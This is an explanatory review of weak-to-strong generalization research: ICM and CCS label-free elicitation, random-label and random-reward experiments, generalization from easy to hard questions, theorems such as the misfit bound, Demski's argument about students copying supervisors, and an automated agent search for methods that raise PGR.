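The main tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model for the maths task and the 70-billion-parameter one for the others. In GSM8K, the model judged solutions to school maths problems. In TruthfulQA, it judged answers to questions that attract common misconceptions, and in Alpaca, it chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

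| Task | Plain prompt | CCS | ICM | Correct labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67% | 77% | 78% | – |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63% | 91% | 92% | – |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53% | 68% | – | 66% |

Each comparison in the Alpaca training set had a label from one person, while each test answer was the majority view of four people. The human training labels were therefore weak in a sense, and the model did slightly better without them. Labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model trained extensively on human feedback, also produced less accurate models than ICM did on all three tasks.

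Wen and colleagues then chose a task that models do better than people, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators averaged 60% on the test questions, and their labels for the 48 training examples were only 53.8% correct. ICM reached about 80%, as high as with correct labels, while prompting with the human labels scored well below that. This is close to the situation weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for, though the human labels were so near chance that they made a weak baseline.

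Models did substantially better when prompted with ICM's labels than with labels that had the same overall accuracy but random errors. The researchers ran this comparison to check whether ICM works simply because models tolerate noisy labels. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, students easily outdid labels with random errors and barely improved on labels whose errors they could reproduce. The results may differ because a prompt contains fewer examples than a long fine-tuning run, which gives random errors less chance to cancel out.

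### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant. They took 5,000 pairs of replies and had the Claude 4 Sonnet base model label which reply in each pair was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". They used a faster version of ICM, which labels examples in batches and fine-tunes the model on some batches to relabel the others. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

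The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. An earlier version of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that an assistant built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. In the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment, another Anthropic reward model graded the replies, so the scores measure how well the replies met that model's standards, which may not match what users want.

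The reward model results are less favourable to ICM. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than 5,000 human labels, but with Claude 4 Sonnet it did worse on average. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. If labels only elicited existing knowledge, one might expect the stronger model to need them less. Wen and colleagues explain that a model's latent abilities limit what ICM can achieve, and that good human labels can exceed this limit on tasks such as maths. They still expect label-free methods to outperform human labels once models are broadly better than people.

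ICM also needs the concept to be salient to the model. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance at predicting this person's choices, because nothing in how the model judges poems pointed to that preference. The researchers add that people would still have to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

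### Random labels and random rewards

Much simpler methods recover most of the same gains. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a few examples in the prompt and labelled them at random. This closed 53 to 93% of the gap between a plain prompt and a prompt with many correct labels. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of a prompt with several correctly labelled ones.

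Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by showing the model the kind of task and the answer format. A weak supervisor's labels come with the same examples, so part of any weak-to-strong gain may have the same cause. But random labels were not always enough, since on GSM8K they levelled off at about 61%, while correct labels reached about 68%.

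Shrivastava and colleagues then combined two parts of ICM by using the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next round's prompt and correcting contradictions along the way. This recovered 83 to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91 to 99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning.

These results came from about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by roughly another 10 points, while the simple label-free methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some collapsed to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues, who did not test ICM itself at this size, interpret the difference as a sign that longer training on correct labels teaches the model something new. If so, a strong ceiling measured on a large dataset partly reflects what the model learned from that training, and a student could fall short of it even after the weak labels had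 elicited everything the model already knew.

Shrivastava and colleagues also question some of the ICM results. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and other researchers reported similar trouble. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match, so one obviously false answer could settle the labels of several difficult ones. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which may have lowered accuracy. On the blog-post task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy with a plain prompt and 78% with correct labels, whereas Wen and colleagues had found about 65% and 80%. The gap that any labels could close shrank from 15 points to 3, perhaps partly because of the prompt's wording.

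Researchers have found something similar in reinforcement learning, where a model normally earns a reward for a correct answer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on a newer set of problems. Both findings weaken what would otherwise look like very strong evidence for elicitation.

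Memorisation is one possible explanation. Given the first 60% of each problem in the older benchmark, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could reconstruct 3.8%. Others argue that the training method amplified a useful habit of reasoning in code, or that stronger models benefit more generally. The survey leaves the question open. An improvement without labels may therefore come from remembered answers as well as from a latent skill.

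*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to look for dormant abilities in OLMo checkpoints from different points in training. Early checkpoints barely improved with random or correct rewards. Later checkpoints improved with correct rewards, and some from mid-training (a stage after the main pretraining) also reached high accuracy with random rewards. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that weak-to-strong gains appear only as pretraining advances.

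A less extreme method is to ask the model the same question many times and reward it for giving its most common answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways this can go wrong. The most common answer in a small sample may not be the model's most common answer overall, or the model's most common answer may be wrong. Taking more samples helps only with the first problem. In the second case, training reinforces the mistake, so labels from outside the model could be useful even if imperfect.

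### Using only some of the weak labels

Lang and colleagues keep the weak supervisor but use its labels selectively. They train a classifier to predict whether the strong model can answer a question correctly. Where it probably can, they replace the weak label with the model's own answer. With GPT-2 as supervisor, this method reached a PGR of 65% on science questions and 15% on BoolQ, compared with 61% and −11% for the confidence loss. It beat both plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss on all three datasets, with either supervisor.

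Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, score each weak label for reliability and drop those that score poorly. On world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the remaining labels matched and sometimes surpassed students trained on correct labels. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that filtering tends to leave easier examples for the student to learn from first.

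Both results are compatible with elicitation, since a capable model may need only a small set of reliable labels. But both methods still use the supervisor to some extent, so they cannot show that its labels were unnecessary.

### Correct labels for easy questions

People can often label easy cases correctly even when they cannot judge hard ones. Hase and colleagues tested whether easy examples are enough to get a model to answer hard questions. They used school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, general-knowledge questions and maths word problems, and ranked difficulty mostly by human measures, such as school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps. Compared with giving Llama-2-70B no examples, putting about ten easy examples in the prompt usually raised its accuracy on hard questions by 70 to 100% as much as hard examples did.

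Larger jumps in difficulty worked less well. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues argue that ten easy examples are unlikely to teach new skills and instead elicit knowledge that applies at any level of difficulty. Trivially simple examples in the same format gave different results, so the format did not explain the whole effect.

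Easy examples can be better training data than hard ones when the hard ones are difficult to label. On the high-school and college questions, when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, models trained on easy questions answered hard questions more accurately than models trained on hard questions. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

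Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by the results of thousands of language models on the same questions. They used a formula from educational testing:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability of j − difficulty of i))

Kordi and colleagues estimated model ability and question difficulty on six benchmarks, using a scale on which a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. They split each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time. Training usually helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between training and test levels widened, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar pattern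 with reinforcement learning, where models trained on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones.

The disagreement may come partly from how difficulty is measured. Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between most human measures of difficulty and their own model-based measure, so questions that people find easy include many that models find hard. Training on what people can label may therefore give a model questions with a wide range of difficulty by its own standards, which could explain why the earlier results were so good. This would help human supervisors only as long as people and models find different things difficult. Kordi and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models, which may have had less left to elicit than the base model used by Hase and colleagues.

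### How a few labels can select an ability

The label-free results strongly support the elicitation reading on ordinary benchmarks. They do not show that labels are unimportant in general, because very little information is enough to choose between abilities. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely abilities takes about 10 bits. CCS needs only one bit, to identify which of two groups of answers is true. If that choice were wrong, a probe that is right 71% of the time would be right only 29% of the time.

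On most benchmarks, the intended concept is also the most salient one, so a prompt is enough to select it. But in the poem task, the model could learn to look for the sun only from labels or a fuller description. For the hurried doctors' medical claims, ICM's output might match either the truth or the doctors' likely verdict, since both give coherent labels, and its score would not show which one the doctors wanted.

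Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that label-free methods often follow a more salient feature than the one the prompt asks for. A weak supervisor's labels might correct this problem if they followed the intended feature often enough, or worsen it if the supervisor's errors followed the more salient one. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, so both outcomes remain possible.

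## What mathematical models of the effect prove

Theorems about weak-to-strong learning use functions simple enough to analyse in place of language models, and give conditions under which a student trained on a supervisor's flawed labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor. In most of them, the student improves because the truth is easier for it to learn than the supervisor's errors. In some theorems, this advantage comes from knowledge the student already has, as the elicitation reading would suggest. In others, it comes from averaging over many labels, which would work even for a student that knew nothing at the start.

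### Mistakes that do not fit

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a theory of why students correct some of their supervisor's wrong labels and do well on cases the supervisor left unlabelled. Older theory treats wrong labels as random noise, but a weak model gives the same wrong answer every time it gets the same question.

Their explanation relies on neighbours, which are inputs that should have the same answer, such as two paraphrases of a film review. Suppose the supervisor mislabels one review but correctly labels most of its paraphrases. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the mistake without getting the paraphrases wrong too, which would contradict many of its training labels. It therefore fits the labels best by getting the mislabelled review right. The same reasoning applies to an unlabelled review if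 enough of its paraphrases are labelled correctly.

For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, the theorem reduces to:

student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half, and c measures how well the correctly labelled cases connect to the mislabelled ones. If the student is right on some large share of the correctly labelled cases, the neighbours of those cases must make up at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of cases, the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels on 20%, and c is 0.8. The student's error is then at most 0.20 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.16. Without the condition on neighbours, the best guarantee would be 0.40. The full theorem adds a penalty for inconsistent answers, and another version requires only that the student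 usually gives neighbouring cases the same answer.

An experiment tested this on film reviews with a very crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly by giving weight to only those two words. It then corrects none of the supervisor's errors and has no basis for judging the unlabelled reviews. The student in the experiment was instead a linear classifier trained on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

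| Reviews | Measured c | Supervisor error | Bound on student error | Student error | Student error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem, and the student errors are the worst of five training runs. The student corrected its supervisor only on the negative reviews, where the theorem predicted it would. On the unlabelled reviews, it did much better than guessing in both groups.

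Measuring c requires knowing which weak labels are wrong. The condition can therefore explain a gain after the fact, but a supervisor who cannot check the answers cannot use it to predict one. The theorem does not mention pretraining, but a student working with text could hardly recognise paraphrases without it. For this reason, Yao and colleagues count the theorem among those that depend on pretraining.

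### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on the gain. Their result covers regression, where the answer is a quantity such as how well a molecule dissolves, and it measures error as the average squared difference from the truth. They call the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's the misfit. The bound is:

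student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.07, the student's error is at most 0.13. These are squared errors, so 0.13 does not mean that the student gets 13% of questions wrong.

The bound requires three assumptions:

1. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds if the student keeps its pretrained features fixed and trains only a final linear layer.
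2. The true function is one of those the student can learn.
3. Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's, as if the student had unlimited weak labels.

The supervisor itself can be any function at all.

The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their answers. The functions the student can learn form a convex region that contains the truth, and the supervisor usually lies outside it. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. The lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving towards the truth. By Pythagoras' theorem, the supervisor's squared distance from the truth is then at least the student's squared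 distance from the truth (its error) plus the student's squared distance from the supervisor (the misfit).

The student improves because its features cannot express part of the supervisor's error. The second assumption, that a linear layer on the student's features can produce the right answer, relies on latent knowledge, since it is unlikely to hold unless pretraining gave the student suitable features.

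Charikar and colleagues show that those features matter by swapping the supervisor and student. When the supervisor had the better features, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. The same thing happened when they gave both models very little pretraining data. The larger model then learned worse features than the smaller one, and training on the smaller model's labels left it less accurate than its supervisor. They conclude that the model with the better features should count as the "strong" one.

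### What the bound leaves out

The bound does not cover yes-or-no questions, which most weak-to-strong experiments use, or full fine-tuning, where the set of learnable functions is generally not convex. It still roughly held in simulations with three kinds of non-convex student. A second version allows for a limited number of weak labels and a true function slightly outside what the student can learn, but it adds error terms. The terms for limited labels shrink so slowly that making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

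These terms matter on real data. In one test on molecules, the researchers tried eight supervisors, and the student's average error was above the simple bound every time. For the best student, the bound was 0.90 and the actual error was 1.07. In another test, four of the eight bounds were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The bound was still useful for ranking supervisors, since the one with the lowest bound produced the best student in both tests.

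Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, replace the inequality with an exact formula for students that fit a linear layer by least squares:

gain = (supervisor error the student cannot represent) − (the student's lowest possible error)

Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.20, and the student cannot represent 0.07 of it. If the student's features can express the truth exactly, its error is 0.07 lower than the supervisor's, at 0.13, as in the misfit bound. If training on correct labels would still leave the student with an error of 0.05, it improves on the supervisor by only 0.02, reaching 0.18. If correct labels would leave it with an error of 0.10, it ends up at 0.23, which is worse than the supervisor. The supervisor's accuracy alone therefore does not determine the result. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two different worlds, but the student's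 error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

A large misfit does not prove improvement either. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the inputs, the supervisor's answers and the trained student are identical, and only the truth differs. In one case, the student's error is 3 lower than its supervisor's. In the other, it is 1 higher, because the supervisor was right about something the student cannot represent. A limited number of correct labels can distinguish the two cases, but no amount of unlabelled data can. For a single supervisor, the number of labels needed depends on the size of the gain and the noise in the labels, not on how many features the student has.

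The bound does not favour the truth over other functions, which is its most serious limitation for the safety reading. The proof assumes nothing about the true function except that it lies in the student's set, so the same inequality holds for every other function in that set. In the example of the hurried doctors, the set might contain both a function that gives the truth about each medical claim and one that predicts the doctors' verdict. Suppose the doctors' labels have a squared distance of 0.20 from the truth and 0.10 from that prediction. With a misfit of 0.07, the student is guaranteed to be within a squared distance of 0.13 of the truth and 0.03 of the prediction. The student is then closer to both than the labels were, but it may still predict the doctors' verdicts better than it predicts the truth.

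### Gains from pretrained features

Yao and colleagues support their checkpoint experiments with a model in which the answer depends on a single hidden direction in a high-dimensional space. They choose a relationship with no overall linear or quadratic trend, so a student that starts from a random direction has almost no information about which way to move. Adapting an earlier proof, they show that if the number of labels grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, such a student makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels.

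One model represents pretraining by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which unlabelled data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the true one, the student starts in a region where training on weak labels keeps it near the truth. The supervisor's bias limits how close the student can get. For three typical functions, the proof guarantees a region only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees wide around the true direction, though in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

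Part of this conclusion is built into the setup, because the researchers chose a task that the student could not learn from scratch. The theorem keeps the student inside the favourable region, so the student should end up closer to the truth than a supervisor outside that region. It does not guarantee a gain over a supervisor already inside, because its limit on the student's distance from the truth is always larger than that supervisor's own distance.

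In Awano and Suzuki's model, each task again depends on one direction, but pretraining gives the student only a smaller subspace that contains it. They prove that the student can find the direction by training on the supervisor's outputs, in a number of steps that depends on the size of the subspace and not on the size of the full space. In their simulation, which used 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, the neurons that met the theorem's starting conditions reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the true direction, where 1 is perfect. This falls between eliciting and teaching, since pretraining supplies the subspace and the weak labels supply the direction within it.

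However, the theorem does not show that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the task itself. The supervisor's error limits how accurately the student can learn the direction. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses the supervisor because it learns the supervisor's one task and keeps its other skills, which the specialised supervisor never had. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels destroyed some of those skills in the same model. But the weakly supervised student also trained on different inputs, almost entirely from the relevant subspace, and this protected its other skills. The weak labels therefore only partly explain why it kept them.

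### Gains without pretraining, or from nearly random labels

Yao and colleagues also list several theorems that hold without pretraining. *Weak-to-strong generalization even in random feature networks, provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose hidden layers keep their random starting values while only the final layer learns. *From linear to nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses a linear supervisor and a nonlinear student, both small convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. In both papers, the student starts with no knowledge of the task but can express patterns its supervisor cannot, and it learns the consistent pattern in the labels more readily than the scattered errors. In the random-feature case, stopping the training early keeps the student from learning the errors as well.

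This kind of student also needs to be able to learn enough of the true function. For random-feature networks, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows that, in two of the cases it covers, the student improves if and only if a "held-out" part of the true function is negligible compared with the supervisor's error. This condition resembles Li and Cai's formula, in which the student's own lowest possible error counts against it.

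*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a supervisor that trains on a small set of correct labels and then labels a much larger set for the student. It proves that as the datasets grow, the supervisor's accuracy on yes-or-no questions falls towards 50% while the student's rises towards 100%. This happens even though the student could represent its supervisor's function exactly and its training forces it to match every weak label, including the wrong ones.

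This is possible because the student has far more features than training examples, and its features give the true direction more prominence than the supervisor's do. Each weak label carries a faint trace of the truth. Over many labels, these traces add up along the prominent direction, while the errors spread thinly over a huge number of other directions. The student's accuracy is:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

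where λ is the ratio of the signal that survives training to the contamination from everything else. A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

The weak labels are nearly random, but the student already has useful features, which Wu and Sahai describe as an idealised version of what a model learns in pretraining. The gain disappears if the supervisor's features are equally good, so a model in this setting cannot improve by labelling data for itself. The weak labels are also essential. PCA on the unlabelled inputs cannot recover the prominent directions, and in some cases the student would fail with only the supervisor's small set of correct labels. Removing the weak labels would therefore eliminate the gain even though it also depends on the student's prior features, so the failure of a label-free method does not show that the student had no latent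 capability to elicit.

### Which part is noise removal and which is elicitation

Some of the gain in these models comes from removing noise. Together, the weak labels already contain the right answer, and the student recovers it because the errors are scattered or hard for it to represent. The theorems for untrained networks show that this can happen without latent knowledge. The 2023 comparison of random and reproducible errors suggests that the same mechanism operates in real models.

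The rest is elicitation, which happens when pretraining makes the right answer easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. In the film-review experiment, the student could use correctly labelled reviews to correct a mislabelled one only because SentenceBERT already represented their meaning. The two parts are mathematically similar because in both the student fails to learn some of the supervisor's errors. They differ in whether the student's tendency to learn the right answers comes from its design or from what it learned in pretraining.

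No theorem gives how much of a language model's gain comes from noise removal and how much from pretrained features. In the Pythia experiments, early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor, while later checkpoints with the same architecture and the same weak labels succeeded. If noise removal were enough, the early checkpoints should have succeeded too, so the gain required pretrained features, at least on those preference tasks. Noise removal may still have added to the gain in the later checkpoints, because better features also make it easier to separate a consistent pattern from scattered errors.

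### Would a strong enough student copy its supervisor?

In an essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2025) argues that the effect must eventually disappear. A student that can represent its supervisor's behaviour, including the mistakes, should settle on that behaviour once it has seen enough labels, because nothing else predicts the labels as well. Demski compares today's students to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical sentences, so the typos don't fit and do little harm, but a much more capable reader could learn to predict the typos too.

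Demski adds that being somewhat stronger than the supervisor is not enough for a student to copy it. Suppose the supervisor assigns a 50% chance to the theory that a coin always lands heads and 50% to the theory that it always lands tails. If it labels each toss separately, its labels look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that has only the same two theories cannot reproduce these labels, because neither theory describes a fair coin. To copy a supervisor, a student must be able to represent the supervisor's uncertainty as well as each of its theories. Demski compares this to emulating an old video game, which takes much more powerful hardware than the game originally needed.

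The misfit bound shows that even with unlimited weak labels, a student can differ from its supervisor if its features cannot express the supervisor's errors. But if a stronger student can express them all, the misfit falls to zero and so does the guaranteed gain. The word-counting student in the film-review example is also in this position, despite being a very simple model, because it can express the particular mistakes its supervisor makes.

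Wu and Sahai's theorem is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the argument, because their student can represent its supervisor, matches all the supervisor's labels and still learns the truth. However, their proof requires that there are not too many weak labels. They expect, but do not prove, that the student will start copying its supervisor once the labels greatly outnumber the student's features, at least with ordinary gradient descent. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, well-prepared students quickly beat their supervisor, but after many more training steps their error gradually rose back towards the supervisor's level.

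Demski's argument therefore looks sound for a student that can represent its supervisor and has far more labels than features. It is weaker as a prediction of what happens when only the student grows, because a larger student has more features and may need more labels before it copies its supervisor. That would fit the 2023 finding that larger students copied fewer errors.

Wu and Sahai expect copying to begin sooner if the supervisor's mistaken direction is moderately prominent among the student's features, as common human errors probably are in a model trained on human writing. Demski raises a similar concern about pretraining data that contains many of the weak model's outputs, since the student would then already be able to imitate the weak model.

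### Limiting the supervisor's influence

Demski proposes changing the training target so that copying the supervisor is no longer the best outcome even in theory. Ordinary Bayesian learning treats each observation as certain, so it rules out anything inconsistent with it. But some weak labels are wrong, so Demski would treat each one as "virtual evidence", which only shifts the odds. If a student gives an answer odds of 2 to 1, a label supporting that answer might double them to 4 to 1, raising the probability from 67% to 80%. Labels that the supervisor is more likely to have got right would shift the odds further.

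Softer updates alone only slow the copying, because enough small shifts can still add up to certainty. Demski would therefore also cap the supervisor's total influence by making later labels count for less. If the first label multiplies the odds by 2, the second by the square root of 2, the third by the fourth root of 2, and so on, then all the labels together can never multiply the odds by more than 4, however many there are.

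This proposal resembles early stopping, which also limits how far weak labels can move the student, and the theory of random-feature networks supports stopping early. But Demski does not prove that a cap would work, and concedes that the formal details, including how to measure a label's influence, are rushed. The right cap would also depend on how trustworthy the supervisor is, and Li and Cai's two worlds suggest that determining this would require some correct labels. The cap limits copying but adds no knowledge, and Demski does not expect it to make superhuman performance more likely or to help with unfamiliar kinds of cases.

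### A ceiling set by the pretraining data

Demski's other main claim is that if weak labels only elicit what the student already knows, as Burns and colleagues proposed, the method should reach roughly the best performance present in the pretraining data. In many fields, that is the performance of top human experts. The method should also work only on the kinds of cases that the data covers. Results beyond these limits would require a different explanation.

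Demski allows for one exception, which is that weak-to-strong training might exceed human performance by drawing on the architecture's ability to extend patterns beyond its data. Language models must have some of this ability, since they can usefully answer questions that nobody has asked before. But the result would then depend on what Demski calls the "alien" tendencies of the architecture, with no human examples to anchor it.

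None of the theorems contains a ceiling at human level. In Li and Cai's formula, the student is limited by the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and by the lowest error its features allow. If the student's features can express the truth and none of the supervisor's mistakes, its error is zero, however poor the supervisor is. But the theorems take the features as given, so they do not show whether pretraining on human text produces features that can express better answers than any in that text. Demski's ceiling depends on whether it does. The ceiling would also be higher for a model that had gained further abilities through reinforcement learning, since weak labels might then elicit skills that no human text demonstrated.

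## Automated search for better methods and a trial on a production model

The theorems describe what a student gains when its features, labels and training method are fixed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen and colleagues instead had AI agents search for any way of training a strong student that raised PGR. In five days, the agents increased the score on chat preferences from 0.23 to 0.97. They optimized only for PGR, so the methods they found are good evidence of what raises it. The highest-scoring methods rely heavily on what the student already knows, and can disregard the teacher's label when it conflicts with the student's own prediction.

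### Nine agents and one score

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. This pair had a large gap in ability, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. All three tasks had two possible answers:

| Task | Training and ordinary test questions | Harder or unfamiliar test questions |
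|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat replies is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Whether a maths solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 (a US competition) |
| Whether a program is correct | TACO, easy to medium | TACO, medium-hard to very hard |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. One trained the student on all the weak labels, another on only the labels the teacher was confident about, and a third on labels drawn from the student's own answers. The fourth trained the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences.

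Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each worked in its own sandbox, without access to the correct labels, and shared findings and code with the others. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The researchers gave each agent a different but deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, though according to Anthropic they still reached almost three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of research steps made the agents less effective, because it pushed them into full training runs before they had run small tests to see whether an idea made sense.

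### Correcting the teacher's labels

One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It treats the teacher's label as evidence about the right answer and combines it with the student's prediction.

The method first asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. The student's preferences give a prior, the probability that reply A is better before anyone consults the teacher. If the teacher then says B, and its labels are right with probability r, Bayes' rule gives:

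P(A is better) = prior × (1 − r) / [prior × (1 − r) + (1 − prior) × r]

Suppose the student gives A a 0.90 chance of being better, and the teacher, which is right 55% of the time, labels B as better. The probability that A is better falls only to 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.055), or 0.88, so the student trains on a target that still favours A. If the teacher were right 95% of the time, the same label would lower the probability to 0.32, and the target would favour B.

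The actual method estimates the teacher's reliability separately for each example, based on the teacher's confidence, how strongly the student favors one label, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the teacher and student agree. It then chooses the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable. Because this calculation uses no correct labels, the reliability estimate depends largely on how well the teacher's labels match the student's predictions. Training on the corrected labels improves the student's predictions, and the method then repeats the estimate, for two rounds in all.

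This procedure elicits the student's latent knowledge, using the teacher's labels as guidance that the student's prior can override. It helps if the prior concerns the task the labels were meant to capture. If the student instead has a strong prior about something else, such as which reply sounds more polished, the procedure will override correct labels.

### Training towards consistent answers

A second method reached 0.93, the highest score among the methods that Wen and colleagues describe step by step. It starts from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the label-free probing method discussed earlier.

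1. The method shows the student each pair of replies in both orders, fits a CCS probe at every layer, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.
2. Because CCS does not show which of its two groups of answers is correct, the method picks the assignment that agrees with the teacher on most examples.
3. It gives a high weight to examples where the probe and the teacher agree, and very little weight to those where they disagree. The student then trains for one pass on a sample drawn according to these weights, with the teacher's probabilities as targets.
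4. An evolution strategy, which improves a model by trial and error, makes small random changes to an added set of parameters. It moves the student towards changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent.
5. The method repeats all this from 16 random starting points and averages the resulting predictions, leaving out the extremes.

In the fourth step, "consistent" means that the student prefers the same reply whichever one comes first. If p₁ is the probability it gives the first reply, and p₂ is the probability it gives the reply in first place after they swap positions, then:

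consistency = 1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|

The consistency score is 1 for a student that gives 0.9 before the swap and 0.1 after it, but only 0.2 for one that gives 0.9 both times, because that student favours whichever option comes first. The strategy multiplies consistency by confidence and averages the result over 200 unlabelled training examples. This step uses no weak labels, so after the first training pass, the student improves only by the standard of its own coherence.

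The method still uses the teacher's labels to decide which of the probe's two groups counts as correct and to supply targets for the training pass. Running it with a handful of correct labels to identify the correct group, and no teacher labels in the training pass, would show how much of the 0.93 depends on weak supervision.

The method may also share the weaknesses of label-free elicitation, such as settling on the wrong feature. Canavan and colleagues tested a range of label-free techniques and combinations of them, and found none that reliably handled three realistic challenges.

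### What the search rewarded

The agents' other methods kept the weak labels in a more central role, and scored lower:

| Method | PGR on chat | Use of the weak labels | What the student contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Orient the probe; one weighted training pass | A probe of its activations, then its own consistency |
| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Evidence to weigh against a prior | The prior |
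| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Train on the half that fits best | Representations that decide which half |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Train on confident labels first, then on all of them | Only what ordinary fine-tuning draws on |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Train models that relabel the data | A measure of how learnable each example is |

Overlap Density applies the neighbour theory from the previous section. It favours a weak label if examples that the student represents similarly have the same label, and if a simple classifier can predict the label from the student's representations. A label that fails these checks is more likely to be one of the teacher's mistakes.

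MDL Curriculum provides the best evidence that the teacher's labels were useful in themselves. It selects examples by the teacher's confidence alone, training the student for two passes on the more confident half of the data and then for three gentler passes on all of it. Its score is about three times the best human result, although one of the methods the researchers tuned also trained on confident labels. Careful use of flawed labels can therefore recover much of the gap without a separate step to extract the student's own predictions. The five results come from programs that differ in many ways, so their ranking does not isolate the effect of relying on the student.

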